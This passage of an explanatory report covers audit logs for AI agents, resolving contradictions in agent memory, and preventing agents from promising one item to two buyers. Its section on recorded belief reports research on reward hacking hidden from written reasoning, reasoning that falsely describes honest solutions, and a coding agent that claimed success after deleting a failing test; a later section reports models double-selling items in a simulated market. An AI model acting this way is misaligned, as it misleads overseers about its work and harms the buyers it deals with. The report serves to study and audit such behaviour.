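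*Auditable Agents* doesn't report either measure for any existing system. Its evidence on current practice comes from a security scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues present the result as indirect evidence, arguing that systems with such basic gaps are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit.

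The inference is plausible but loose, because a program can check its inputs badly and still log them all. The count also needs caution, because when the researchers ran a later version of the same scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 findings as likely false alarms. The six projects are all open-source, and most are research software, so the scan gives no information about commercial agents. *Auditable Agents* is more useful for its definitions than for its description of the field, and it gives no guidance on what score is high enough.

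Later analysis can't recover fields that nobody stored. In a further experiment, Nian and colleagues hid statistical signals in the text that each agent wrote. With four to six agents working together, this method correctly attributed between 82% and 87% of the tokens in the final text. That helps establish who wrote what, but it would not recover a missing stock figure.

### What "the agent believed" can mean

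With a complete record, an auditor can say that the agent's input included "two in stock, one promised" when it wrote to Ben. The record supports the claim that "the agent believed that one was free" only in the sense of recorded belief. A model may overlook a figure in its input or follow a habit from its training, so the agent could have sent Ben the same message even if the lookup had returned only one in stock.

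The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can suggest what influenced a choice, but it is another output of the model and can omit what drove that choice. If the reasoning reads "two in stock, one promised, so one is free", the figure presumably mattered. Researchers had tested for such omissions well before the current models, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reached the conclusion stated in its title.

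Training can make the omissions worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a solution that scores well without doing the task as intended. The figures below come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty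 caused the drop in the first run.

This was a small run and not part of any released model, so the percentages don't carry over to the agent in a microscope shop. They do show how an auditor should treat reasoning that mentions no shortcut. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 200 of 1,000 tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. At the first rate, 22 shortcuts go unmentioned, so about 2.7% of the tasks whose reasoning mentions no shortcut contain one. At the second rate, 73 go unmentioned and the share is 8.3%. The reasoning in these tasks looks the same at either rate, and the auditor usually has no way to know which rate applies.

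Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is "chain of thought", the written reasoning). It points out that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and an auditor may want to tell the two apart. The reasoning can also be false rather than incomplete. In experiments with openly available models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour took shortcuts while their reasoning described an honest solution.

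Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that one model often spelled out its plans to subvert a task, and that a second model could spot many such cases by reading them. An admission is good evidence, and even at the end of Google's run the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. The log should therefore keep whatever reasoning the provider returns, which is sometimes only a summary, and label it as the model's output. Some analysis tools reconstruct reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, as Wang and colleagues describe. Such a reconstruction is a guess made later by other software, so it belongs outside the action record.

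An agent's account of its own results needs the same care. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. The outcome field should therefore be based on the outside service's reply, such as a mail service's delivery notice. If the agent's own report is the only evidence, the outcome is better recorded as unknown.

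### Replaying the inputs and rerunning the model

An auditor who has the full record can *replay* an action by stepping through the stored inputs and outputs to see what the model received and what it answered. The auditor can also *rerun* the action by sending the stored inputs to a model again and collecting a new answer. A replay is evidence of what happened on day 3, while a rerun is an experiment that may turn out differently.

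There are several reasons for this. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and Banu lists such variable outputs among the standing difficulties of building agents. The provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since. The shop's program may also have changed, so that it now gives the model the same facts in a different order. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that addresses this last problem by saving the agent's complete state under version control, the method programmers use to keep every earlier version of their code. A separate tool can analyse the logs without the running agent. An operator can also restore any past state, which brings back what surrounded the model, but a new call to the model would still be a rerun.

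Reruns can test which inputs matter, but a rerun of Ben's enquiry can't confirm or disprove the log, whether the agent repeats the promise or refuses. To test the stock figure, the auditor changes "2 in stock" to "1 in stock", leaves everything else alone and runs the enquiry 100 times. If the agent still promises a microscope in 40 of those runs, the stock figure had less influence than the written reasoning may have suggested. If it never promises one, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of promises is below about 3% for that version of the model and that enquiry. This is better evidence of what drove the choice than the model's own explanation, although it concerns the agent's tendencies and not the single choice on day 3.

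The agent's tools must be disconnected during reruns, or Ben will receive 100 messages. Stored replies can replace the tools as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If it requests something new, such as the price on day 3, an as-of query can retrieve it, provided the shop's software hasn't overwritten its old prices.

### Full capture or summaries

Recording everything seems to require a lot of storage mainly because the same text is repeated. At each step, an agent's program typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. If a session has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or about 10 megabytes at four characters per token. Only 100,000 of those tokens, or 0.4 megabytes, are not repeats. The sensible design stores each piece of text once and has every step refer to it.

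*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends a log of this kind, with entries that consist mostly of identifiers, labels and hashes, and the full content in a separate store. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, and any change to the text produces a different one. Logging also adds little time. Nian and colleagues measured a system that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the rules and writes a signed record of it. The system added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 23.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases, whereas a model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to answer.

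Privacy is the harder problem. The record of the promise to Ben contains his message but also shows that Ada has reserved a microscope, so the seller can't simply give Ben the record if he asks for it. If the text is in a separate content store, the seller can restrict access to it or delete it after a time and still keep the log. The seller can't recover deleted text from the remaining fingerprint, but can use the fingerprint to confirm that another copy, such as one Ben kept, is genuine. The fingerprint doesn't fully protect short, predictable texts, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of "1 in stock" and "2 in stock" and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a random string to the text before computing the fingerprint and to delete the string along with the text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between detailed records and rules that require companies to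 hold little personal data, but they leave open which privacy methods would preserve enough detail for an audit. The law also sets requirements for what a company must log.

Summaries take little storage and reveal less, but they tend to omit details an audit needs. For example, "The agent checked availability and confirmed the order" would be true whether the lookup had returned one microscope or two. If the agent writes the summary, it may also describe its own actions too favorably.

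A seller could keep full records only for actions with consequences, such as promises, payments and messages to outsiders. Every session would still have to be captured in full at first, because the lookups come before the action and the software can't predict at 10:14:02 that a promise will follow at 10:14:10. The seller could hold the text for a few weeks, then delete it for sessions that led to no promise or payment. The holding period would have to be longer than clerks usually take to enter a sale and customers usually take to complain.

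### Signs of a log that will fail an audit

Most of these faults show up in a sample of a few dozen entries, before there is any dispute.

- Entries name a tool but contain neither its arguments nor its reply.
- Entries refer to a fact by name ("microscope stock") and not by version, so anyone who follows the reference finds today's figure.
- The model field contains a name such as "latest", which the provider can point at a different model next month.
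- Every outcome is a success. Real services time out and permission checks refuse things, so a log without a single failure, refusal or unknown outcome probably has no place for them.
- An empty approval field could mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody logged the approval.
- A reviewer has to work out by hand which lookup supported which promise. *LEDGER*, a tool for reviewing agent sessions (not the memory design of the same name), exists because flat lists of events impose this work. It links each claim to the actions and files that support it.
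- An outside party's list is longer than the log. If the mail service shows 50 messages from the agent and the log has 47, the action coverage rate for messages is at most 94%. The comparison is worth making because, as Wang and colleagues found, most logging systems sit inside the agent's own software and few combine this with observation from outside. An agent that sends a message by a route its developers didn't foresee may leave no entry at all.

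## Settling contradictions in what an agent has stored

An action record points to the facts that an agent read. In a shop, clerks enter many of these facts as rows with a definite product and date. But software has to build the facts in an agent's own memory from conversations, documents and tool results, which often disagree. When they do, the software needs a rule for selecting the value the agent will see next, and an auditor may later want to know why that value was selected.

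### From a message to a dated fact

Suppose Ben writes on 20 May that he moved to Leeds two weeks ago. A language model turns the message into a key (Ben's home city), a value (Leeds) and a valid time, and the database adds the transaction time, 20 May. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) was early in bringing this pair of times into agent memory. Zep keeps four timestamps for each fact and uses the message's date to interpret phrases such as "two weeks ago", so it would date the move to 6 May.

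Other designs would date it differently. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) lets the calling program supply the valid time, typically the date of the conversation, which here is 20 May. *post-graph-rag* stores a date only if the text states one and treats an undated fact as valid at every moment. If the shop posted a parcel to Ben's old address on 10 May, the address was already wrong under Zep's date but still right under the conversation's date.

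Stated dates can be wrong too. *SodaMem* (2026) notes that users often misremember dates, for instance by saying "two months ago" about something that happened three months ago. Its search therefore favours facts whose dates match the question but doesn't exclude the rest.

The key causes more trouble than the date. If the software files Leeds under "residence" when the old city is under "home city", it doesn't detect a contradiction, so no rule for settling one can help and both cities stay marked as current. If it files the city of Ben's office under "home city", his real home city drops out. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, introduced both errors on purpose. When the software failed to link 20% of updates to the facts they replaced, 37% of the prompts it prepared for the model contained an outdated value. When it wrongly merged facts at the same rate, the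 current value was missing for 22.5% of queries. On LongMemEval, a public set of questions about long chat histories, the software had to generate its own keys and linked at most 6.2% of updates correctly.

### What counts as a contradiction

In *TOKI*, Wang (2026) defines two facts as contradictory if they have the same subject and property, different values, and valid times that share at least one moment. In Wang's example, a memory lists Alice's medication as penicillin from March onwards, and on 15 April another writer records amoxicillin for an overlapping period. If the penicillin entry had ended on the day the amoxicillin entry began, the half-open periods would not overlap, and the two facts would describe an ordinary change of medication.

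The test assumes that a property has one value at a time. It would report a contradiction for a patient who takes two drugs, although both facts are true, so a developer has to decide in advance which properties can have several values.

Facts that fail the test may not all need the same treatment. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes newer states, user corrections, and values that are each true in their own context, and warns against applying a single newest-wins rule to all of them. Suppose a shop's memory contains both "two in stock" and "one in stock" for a microscope. If somebody has just bought one, the first figure was right until the sale. If a clerk miscounted, it was never right. If one figure is for the shop and the other for the warehouse, both are right and the key is too vague to tell them apart.

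### Four ways to pick a winner

Wang sorts the methods used in existing systems into four policies.

| Policy | Result for Alice | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Latest wins | Amoxicillin, the later entry | A late report of an old fact displaces a newer one |
| Best-supported wins | The entry with the higher confidence score | The score may be wrong |
| Wait for confirmation | Undecided until a clinician answers | The agent may have to act in the meantime |
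| Fixed policy | The entry favoured by a table of rules, such as a list of approved drugs | The rule may not fit the case |

"Latest" can mean the latest to arrive or the latest to become true. *TEM* (2026) ranks versions by the order of the sessions they came from and assumes that updates arrive in that order. Suppose a clerk counts three microscopes on day 3, after a delivery, and on day 4 a colleague enters a count of one from day 1. An agent that uses the last count to arrive will conclude that there is one microscope. In a test by Deng and Sinchaisri, when 30% of the facts had updates that arrived out of order, the share of queries that returned the current value with no outdated or misattributed one fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting by the time stated in each update eliminated the drop.

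An agent that waits for confirmation needs a way to store an open question. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes a system that marks a value as contested and keeps the alternative beside it until later evidence settles the matter. Until then, the agent still sees the older value, with a flag. Qin and Lu tested the system on 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and nothing showed which report was newer or more reliable. It flagged every conflict, and after a later check had settled the conflict, it gave the right location 97.9% of the time. A store that kept both reports and left the comparison to the model was right in 57.1% of cases. Graphiti, the engine inside Zep, was right in 39.3%, because it usually chose one report on arrival.

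All three systems ran on a small model with about 4 billion parameters. In another of Qin and Lu's tests, using a larger model to extract facts raised Graphiti's accuracy from 15% to 77%, so part of its poor result here may be due to the small model. The advantage of leaving a conflict open doesn't depend on the model's size, because any system that must choose at once has to guess when nothing favours either report.

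A fixed policy can be simple. In *post-graph-rag*, a developer lists relations that can't both be true, such as "friend of" and "enemy of", and the later document takes precedence. This needs no model and always gives the same result. But *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) describes conflicts that no such rule can settle. A user may report one preference while their behaviour suggests another, and if nobody knows which source is more reliable, any ranking of the two is arbitrary.

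### TOKI's paired rows

Wang's system, TOKI, supports all four policies in one bitemporal table. When a new fact contradicts a stored one, the software applies the chosen policy, closes the loser's transaction time if the loser was already in the table, and makes the winner current. It also writes an *audit row* containing the conflicting facts, their combined origins, the policy and the time. Ordinary queries return only *current rows*, so the agent doesn't retrieve the penicillin entry by accident, but an auditor can still look it up. If several stored facts contradict the new one, the software reports an error.

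The published procedure doesn't fully handle facts that change over time. It closes the old row without inserting a shortened version, unlike the mortgage company's software, which inserted one when Eva sold her apartment. If Alice really switched drugs on 15 April, a query of today's table for her medication in March would find nothing. The audit row would still contain the answer, but a developer would do better to insert the shortened row as well.

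TOKI is mainly an attempt to prevent three failures. Wang calls them replay inconsistency, belief-drift skew and audit erasure.

**A rerun picks another winner.** Many systems ask a language model to judge whether a new fact replaces an old one, and a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. If it picks amoxicillin with probability *p*, the chance that two independent runs disagree is

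*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.8 that is 32%. Voting lowers this rate but doesn't eliminate it. *MEMOIR* (2026) asks a judge the same question in three different wordings and retires the old fact if more than 60% of the verdicts (at least two of the three) favour the new one. If each verdict independently favoured the new fact with probability 0.8, the majority would favour it with probability 0.896, and two rounds of voting would still disagree 19% of the time.

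The software should ask the model to settle each contradiction only once, then reuse its verdict. Before changing any fact, it stores the verdict under a key made from everything that went into the question: the facts compared, the prompt, the model version, its settings and a fingerprint of any tool output. If the same question comes up again, perhaps after a crash, the software uses the key to find the stored verdict instead of asking the model again. Without a key, it couldn't tell which question a verdict had answered. If the key left out the model version, the software could mistake an old model's verdict for the new model's.

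Wang proves that if a judge's answers can vary and the software doesn't store and reuse them in this way, some rerun will produce a different winner. In tests with a shared judge, TOKI gave the same answer in all 245 pairs of runs. Five versions without the log, four of them imitations of existing systems, gave different answers in 17% to 20% of pairs on average. The judge always gave the same answer on 17 of 30 calibration questions. The log makes a result repeatable but not necessarily correct, because it also preserves wrong verdicts.

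**Concurrent revisions corrupt a belief.** Suppose that, in the facts stored about Alice's medication, penicillin has a confidence score of 0.8 and amoxicillin 0.6. One process reads both scores and stores "penicillin" as the current belief, while another raises amoxicillin to 0.9. The two processes change different rows, so many databases accept both changes, and the stored belief is still penicillin even though amoxicillin now has the higher score. TOKI prevents this by treating all the facts about Alice's medication as one item, so that changes to any of them must take effect one after another.

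**The losing fact disappears.** This is the overwriting problem again, and the audit row exists to prevent it.

### The comparison of eight systems

Wang checked eight systems for the three failures, using their published designs and, where possible, their running code. In the table, "yes" means the failure can occur, and a dash means Wang gave no verdict.

| System | Rerun picks another winner | Concurrent revisions corrupt a belief | Losing fact disappears |
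|---|---|---|---|
| mem0, version 2 | – | – | Yes |
| mem0, version 3 | Yes | Yes by design, no in the running code | Yes |
| Graphiti | Yes | – | Yes |
| Letta | – | Yes | Yes |
| Zep | – | Yes | Yes |
| MIRIX | Yes | Yes | – |
| WorldDB | No | No | No |
| TOKI | No | No | No |

WorldDB avoids all three failures because it doesn't use a model to decide what to store. TOKI is the only system in the comparison that uses a model to judge contradictions and still avoids all three. Wang defined the failures and built TOKI to prevent them, so this result is not very surprising.

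The last column is also hard to reconcile with other descriptions of Zep and Graphiti. Rasmussen and colleagues say they keep a replaced fact and mark it invalid, as do Qin and Lu. Wang counts any system without a versioned audit row as losing the fact, which is a stricter standard than most readers would expect. However, Zep does lose any different end date it had stored earlier for a fact, because it records that the fact has ended by overwriting that date.

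Wang found no clear difference between how well TOKI and mem0, Graphiti or Zep answered a shared set of 50 questions, but the set was too small to detect a modest difference. Wang also states that the tests with several simultaneous writers used a single database server, and that the guarantee of repeatable verdicts covers one fixed combination of model, prompt and settings. Some tests used artificial conflicts built to trigger a particular failure.

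### LEDGER's rules for conflicting sources

*LEDGER*, the memory design for agents that work on software, uses a model to extract facts and fixed rules for every choice between them. The rules depend on a ranking of sources. User messages, tool results and code changes rank 3, documents rank 2, and the agent's own messages and tool calls rank 1.

| Rule | When it applies | What the software does |
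|---|---|---|
| Restate | The new value matches the current one | Adds the source to the existing entry |
| Supersede | The value differs and the source ranks at least as high | Closes the old entry and opens a new one |
| Dispute | The value differs and the source ranks lower | Keeps the claim for audit and never shows it to the agent |
| Introduce | No current value exists and the source has rank 2 or 3 | Opens an entry |
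| Hold | No current value exists and the source has rank 1 | Keeps the claim as unconfirmed |

*LEDGER* illustrates the rules with the database that a payments service runs on.

| Day | Source | Claim | Rule | Current value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Introduce | PostgreSQL 14 |
| 3 | README file | PostgreSQL 12 | Dispute | PostgreSQL 14 |
| 5 | User | PostgreSQL 14 | Restate | PostgreSQL 14 |
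| 9 | Migration log | PostgreSQL 16 | Supersede | PostgreSQL 16 |

On day 10, a question about the present returns version 16, and a question about day 6 returns version 14. Under a latest-wins policy, the outdated README would have replaced the right answer for two days. The ranking can also get things wrong. If the user had misremembered the version and the README had been correct, the same rule would have suppressed the correct version until a source of rank 3 supplied it. A faulty tool result also overrides the user.

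The researchers used simulated histories of coding projects to test a version of the design that searches the raw conversation when the stored facts contain no answer. This version answered 94.3% of questions correctly on the data they used during development, against 82.1% for full replay, which sends the model the entire history with every question. On held-out data, the scores were 91.1% and 83.3%, so the lead shrank from 12.2 points to 7.8. Full replay often failed because the model received all the conflicting claims and chose the wrong one. On the development data, 65 of its 512 answers contained a wrong value, and in 45 of those the model had used an outdated document or an agent's guess instead of what the user said.

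These histories favoured *LEDGER*, because the team wrote them along with the memory, and false claims came only from documents and the agent, as the ranking assumes. On LongMemEval, which the team didn't design, the two methods tied at 74.8%. With 210 questions, a true difference of up to about six points in either direction remains plausible. For this test *LEDGER* always added passages of raw conversation to its facts, and it sent the model about 1,100 tokens per question, 1% of what full replay needed. The stored facts alone scored 41.0%, because many questions depended on a single detail from a long chat, and the extractor had not stored that detail. All the answers came from GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025. Current models may cope better with a full history, although they would still have to read a hundred times as much text.

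### The clerk's late entry under LEDGER

*LEDGER* ignores dates in the text and starts a fact's valid time when somebody states the fact, so it records "we migrated last Tuesday" as a migration today. Suppose it stores the microscope seller's stock, and on day 4 the clerk reports that one microscope was sold on day 1. The clerk ranks as a user, so the software accepts the new figure, but it ends "two in stock" and starts "one in stock" on day 4 instead of day 1.

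| Question about the stock on day 3 | *LEDGER* | Bitemporal table |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on day 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Asked on day 5 | 2 | 1 |

Both give the right recorded belief for when the agent wrote to Ben, so neither would lead an auditor to blame the agent. But they differ on who else made a mistake. *LEDGER* treats the late entry as a later sale, so the clerk appears to have sold a microscope that already had a buyer, and the shop customer appears to have come last even though they came first.

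The scores on the simulated coding histories don't reflect this problem, because those histories record every change as it happens. The fix is to store the date the clerk gives as the valid time and keep the original message attached, in case the clerk has the date wrong.

### When an old value comes back

A memory that handles ordinary updates well can still fail when a value it has retired reappears. The table shows two versions of the shop's week, both using an old stock sheet written on day 0.

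| Day | The agent rereads an old sheet | The stock really returns to two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stock sheet: two | Stock sheet: two |
| 4 | Clerk's entry: one | Clerk's entry: one |
| 6 | The agent opens the sheet from day 0 again: two | The clerk finds that the microscope sold was a different model: two |
| Right answer | One | Two |

If the memory receives only the product, the figures and the order in which they arrived, both weeks look like "two, one, two". Yadav (2026) proves in *When Old Facts Return* that no fixed rule using only that information can be right in both cases, because the same input must produce the same output and the right outputs differ. A better model wouldn't help, because the input contains nothing that distinguishes the two weeks.

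Yadav then measured how much rereading old statements can reduce accuracy, using 130 simple changes drawn from software fixes, each with an old value and a new one. A memory that retired old values answered 98.5% of questions about the current value correctly. When Yadav fed it the old statements again, word for word, its accuracy fell to 10.8%. The right answers had not changed, but the memory treated each repetition as a new change. A plain search that did not track time scored 53.1% on the same material.

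A guard that refuses to restore any retired value brought accuracy back to 97.7%. But Yadav tested the guard only after seeing the failure, and on the same cases, none of which included a value that had really changed back to an earlier one. In the right-hand column of the table, the guard would keep the stock at one, and the agent would turn away a customer it could have served. Without the guard, rereading the old sheet could lead the agent to promise a microscope that doesn't exist. The experiment doesn't show how often agents reread outdated sources in practice. Yadav took the 130 changes from a pool of 707 fixes, most of which altered how a program worked and couldn't be reduced to a single value.

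To tell the two weeks apart, the software needs to know where each claim came from. If it dates the reread figure by the sheet (day 0) rather than by the reading (day 6), the figure only repeats an entry already stored. The clerk's discovery should reach the software as a retroactive correction that identifies the entry it corrects. Yadav adds that the software must check who is making the correction, since otherwise any document labelled a correction could restore an old value.

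A user may also say that a stored value is wrong without giving the right one. In an example from Qin and Lu, an agent's memory changes a client's budget from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user says that $50,000 was a mistake. To restore $30,000, the memory needs the old figure and a link showing that $50,000 replaced it. In 140 tests, Qin and Lu's system recovered the earlier value every time it had stored the mistaken update. A version that deleted old values never recovered the earlier one, and neither did Graphiti, which keeps old values but has no operation for making one current again.

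Software can keep old values but leave them out of the agent's prompt unless somebody asks about the past. An agent about to promise a microscope, for example, needs only the current figure. In Yadav's experiments, accuracy on questions about the present fell from 95.4% to 84.6% when the prompt included the retired value ("was A; is now B"). The experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might lose less accuracy.

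## Keeping an agent from promising one thing to two parties

An agent can have the right stock figure and still promise one item to two people. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in a simulated second-hand market. Each market has 100 agents that trade with one another on behalf of invented users, using goods from a public sample of eBay listings. Three base markets, each running on a single model, first traded for 30 simulated days. The researchers then copied each market at day 30 and ran the copies for seven more days, with one of five tested models controlling 20 of the agents. They tested each model in each market with ordinary instructions, with sales targets and deadlines, and with instructions to exploit other traders, for a total of 45 continuations.

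The platform does not reserve an item when a buyer and a seller agree, so a seller with one tablet can accept two offers for it, and the platform stores both. Wang and colleagues chose this design because people on real marketplaces can arrange sales directly through messages, which leaves the seller to keep track of them.

### Double promises under ordinary instructions and deadlines

Under ordinary instructions, all five models promised a single unit to several buyers. In the table, an attempt is an action that would commit a unit already promised to someone else, including a few the platform blocked. An attempt counts as carried through if at least two deals for the unit were completed, or if one ended in a cancellation, a missed meeting or silence.

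| Tested model | Attempts, ordinary | Attempts, deadlines | Carried through, ordinary | Carried through, deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 30 | 15 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 37 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| All five | 71 | 107 | 58 | 95 |

The deadline instructions asked agents to make three sales within five days and two purchases within three days. They also told agents to sell only what they owned and not to treat the pressure as a reason to break rules. The instructions to exploit other traders, which suggested listing the same item several times, led to 116 attempts, not many more than the deadline instructions did.

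Agents under deadlines also traded more, which alone would produce more clashes. Only a seller can promise an item twice, and deals with a tested agent as the seller rose by 18%, from 916 to 1,084, while attempts rose by 51%. If attempts had risen at the same rate as those deals, that would explain 13 of the 36 additional attempts. Counting purchases as well, committed deals rose by 32%, from 1,457 to 1,921. Growth at that rate would have brought attempts to about 94, explaining 23 of the 36.

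Even that calculation may overstate the effect of the deadlines. A clash takes two deals over the same item, so clashes can multiply faster than deals when more buyers compete for the same stock. If clashes grew with the square of the number of sales, 18% more sales would mean 40% more clashes, or 99 attempts, leaving only eight to attribute to the deadlines. The share of the tested sellers' deals that ended in a completed sale of a unit that had already gone to someone else was also lower under deadlines (12.6%) than under ordinary instructions (13.8%), though this count includes items that a seller had sold earlier and then listed again. The deadlines probably made the agents somewhat more careless, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once.

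Each seller could see its accepted deals and scheduled meetings, which gave it the information it needed, although no field marked a particular unit as promised. In 207 of the 18,929 views shown to agents under ordinary instructions, a single listing already had two or more accepted deals. In 34 of those cases, the seller then accepted or countered another offer for it. One GPT-5.5 seller promised its only tablet to a buyer for $27, offered it to a second buyer as a backup, and confirmed both sales. When confirming the first, it noted "a potential double sale situation which is problematic" in its written reasoning. Sellers considered promising the unit twice in their reasoning for 24 of the 71 attempts and didn't mention it in 32. The reasoning was missing for the other 15.

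These figures are not error rates for a live marketplace. The ordinary prompt told agents to treat availability as a hard constraint, but it also told them to take any profitable action at once. Buyers who inspected an item saw the quality stored with the listing even if the item was gone, and many therefore confirmed purchases that a real buyer would have refused. The versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 date from March and April 2026, and newer models may do better. The same models might also do better with a "promised" field, which nobody has tested here. The platform's design matters more than any of this, because a platform that reserved each unit on acceptance would have blocked the second promise whatever the model did.

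### What a commitment consists of

To refuse a second promise, a program needs an exact description of the first. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

The debtor promises the creditor that if the antecedent (a condition) comes true, the consequent (the promised result) will too. The promise to Ben could be written C(seller, Ben, Ben pays by day 6, Ben receives a microscope by day 8).

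Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, give the states that a commitment can pass through.

| State | Meaning | In Ben's case |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor has made the promise | The agent sends its message |
| Detached | The condition has come true, so the promise is now unconditional | Ben pays on day 5 |
| Discharged | The promised result has come true | Ben receives a microscope |
| Violated | The condition came true, but the result did not follow in time | Ben has paid and has no microscope by the end of day 8 |
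| Expired | The condition did not come true in time | Ben has not paid by the end of day 6 |

A commitment does not have to go through every state. The seller may hand over the microscope before Ben pays, which discharges the promise without detaching it first.

*Cupid* is a language that turns each commitment state into a database query. In one example, a merchant's quote is open for ten days, and the merchant must ship within five days of payment. A query for violated commitments returns the customers who paid on time but whose goods did not ship on time. *Cupid* gives each event a single timestamp and treats an event as known once it has occurred. Suppose a customer pays on day 9, but the bank's notice doesn't reach the merchant until day 11. If the merchant queries its records early on day 11, before the notice arrives, the quote appears to have expired, so the merchant may sell the item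 to somebody else. If the payment record includes both dates, an auditor can later establish that the customer paid in time and that the merchant had no record of the payment when it sold the item.

The formula for a commitment doesn't show whether the seller has promised the same item twice. C(seller, Ada, …) and C(seller, Ben, …) are each sound, and they conflict only when the stock can't cover both, but neither formula includes the stock. Chopra and Singh advise putting identifiers into the condition and the result, partly so that each customer gets a different copy of a book. If the promised result is "microscope 2" instead of "a microscope", a program can search for two open commitments that name the same unit. For interchangeable goods, the program has to count the units promised in open commitments and compare the total with the stock.

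An agent can also discuss one item with several people without promising it to any of them. Letia and Groza, in *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, follow contract law and treat a promise as an open offer until the other side accepts it. Until then, the party that made the offer can cancel it without breach. In their auction example, the auctioneer asks for bids, each bid is an open offer, and nobody owes anything until the auctioneer accepts one. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), on agents that bargain with many sellers at once, lists accidental commitments among the dangers and recommends separating tentative actions from binding ones.

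Two other designs build this separation into their rules. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a proposal becomes binding only when the other party accepts the same version of it. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a promise written by a model takes effect only through an agreed authorisation procedure. Such rules work among parties who have agreed to them. Ben has not, so whether "We have a microscope for you" binds the seller is a legal question.

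### Messages that cross

Two parties can follow the rules, keep perfect logs and still disagree about what one has promised the other. In an example from Chopra and Singh, a bookseller offers Alice a book for $12. Alice sends the money while the bookseller is cancelling the offer, and the two messages cross.

| Order of events | For the bookseller | For Alice |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sends the offer | Receives the offer |
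| Second | Sends the cancellation | Sends the payment |
| Third | Receives the payment | Receives the cancellation |
| Conclusion | The payment came too late, and no book is due | The cancellation came too late, and the book is due |

Something similar happens when the bookseller repeats an unanswered offer while Alice's rejection is on its way. The last message Alice sees is an offer, but the last one the bookseller sees is her rejection.

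One remedy is to make each party wait for the other's acknowledgement, but then a seller couldn't withdraw an offer without the buyer's cooperation. Chopra and Singh avoid the wait with rules fixed in advance. Repeating an offer that has already existed has no effect, so a seller who wants to renew it must give it a new identifier. The parties also agree beforehand whether payment or cancellation wins if the two messages cross. If payment wins, a bookseller who receives money after cancelling must restate the promise. If cancellation wins, Alice must release the bookseller when the cancellation arrives. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer either. They prove that under these rules, once all messages have arrived, a creditor never counts on a commitment that the debtor doesn't recognise. The proof assumes that no message gets lost and that messages from one party to another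 arrive in the order sent. It doesn't cover cheating, such as paying after the cancellation has arrived.

A buyer and seller can agree about a promise even when the seller doesn't have the goods to keep it. Suppose a seller with one microscope cancels an offer to Ada and promises the microscope to Ben a minute later, while Ada's payment is on its way. If payments override cancellations, the seller will owe Ada and Ben a microscope each, and both buyers' records will agree with the seller's. To avoid this, the seller has to hold the microscope until no payment from Ada can still arrive. If cancellations override payments, the seller can offer the microscope to Ben at once and owes Ada only a refund.

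### Holding money and stock before promising

*From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) describes a procedure that places such holds automatically. Its design, Talea, coordinates agents that belong to different companies. In the paper's example, an airline needs 300 rooms for stranded passengers and has to buy them from three competing hotels out of one budget. The agents negotiate, but they can't bind anyone. Every binding message goes through a gateway, a conventional program that each company runs to check its agent's authority and its own resources.

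1. *Offer.* A hotel's agent states the rooms, the price, all possible charges and a deadline for the hotel's decision. Nobody holds anything yet.
2. *Acceptance.* The airline's gateway checks the budget and holds the most that the deal could cost. Only then does it send the acceptance, which refers to one exact version of the offer.
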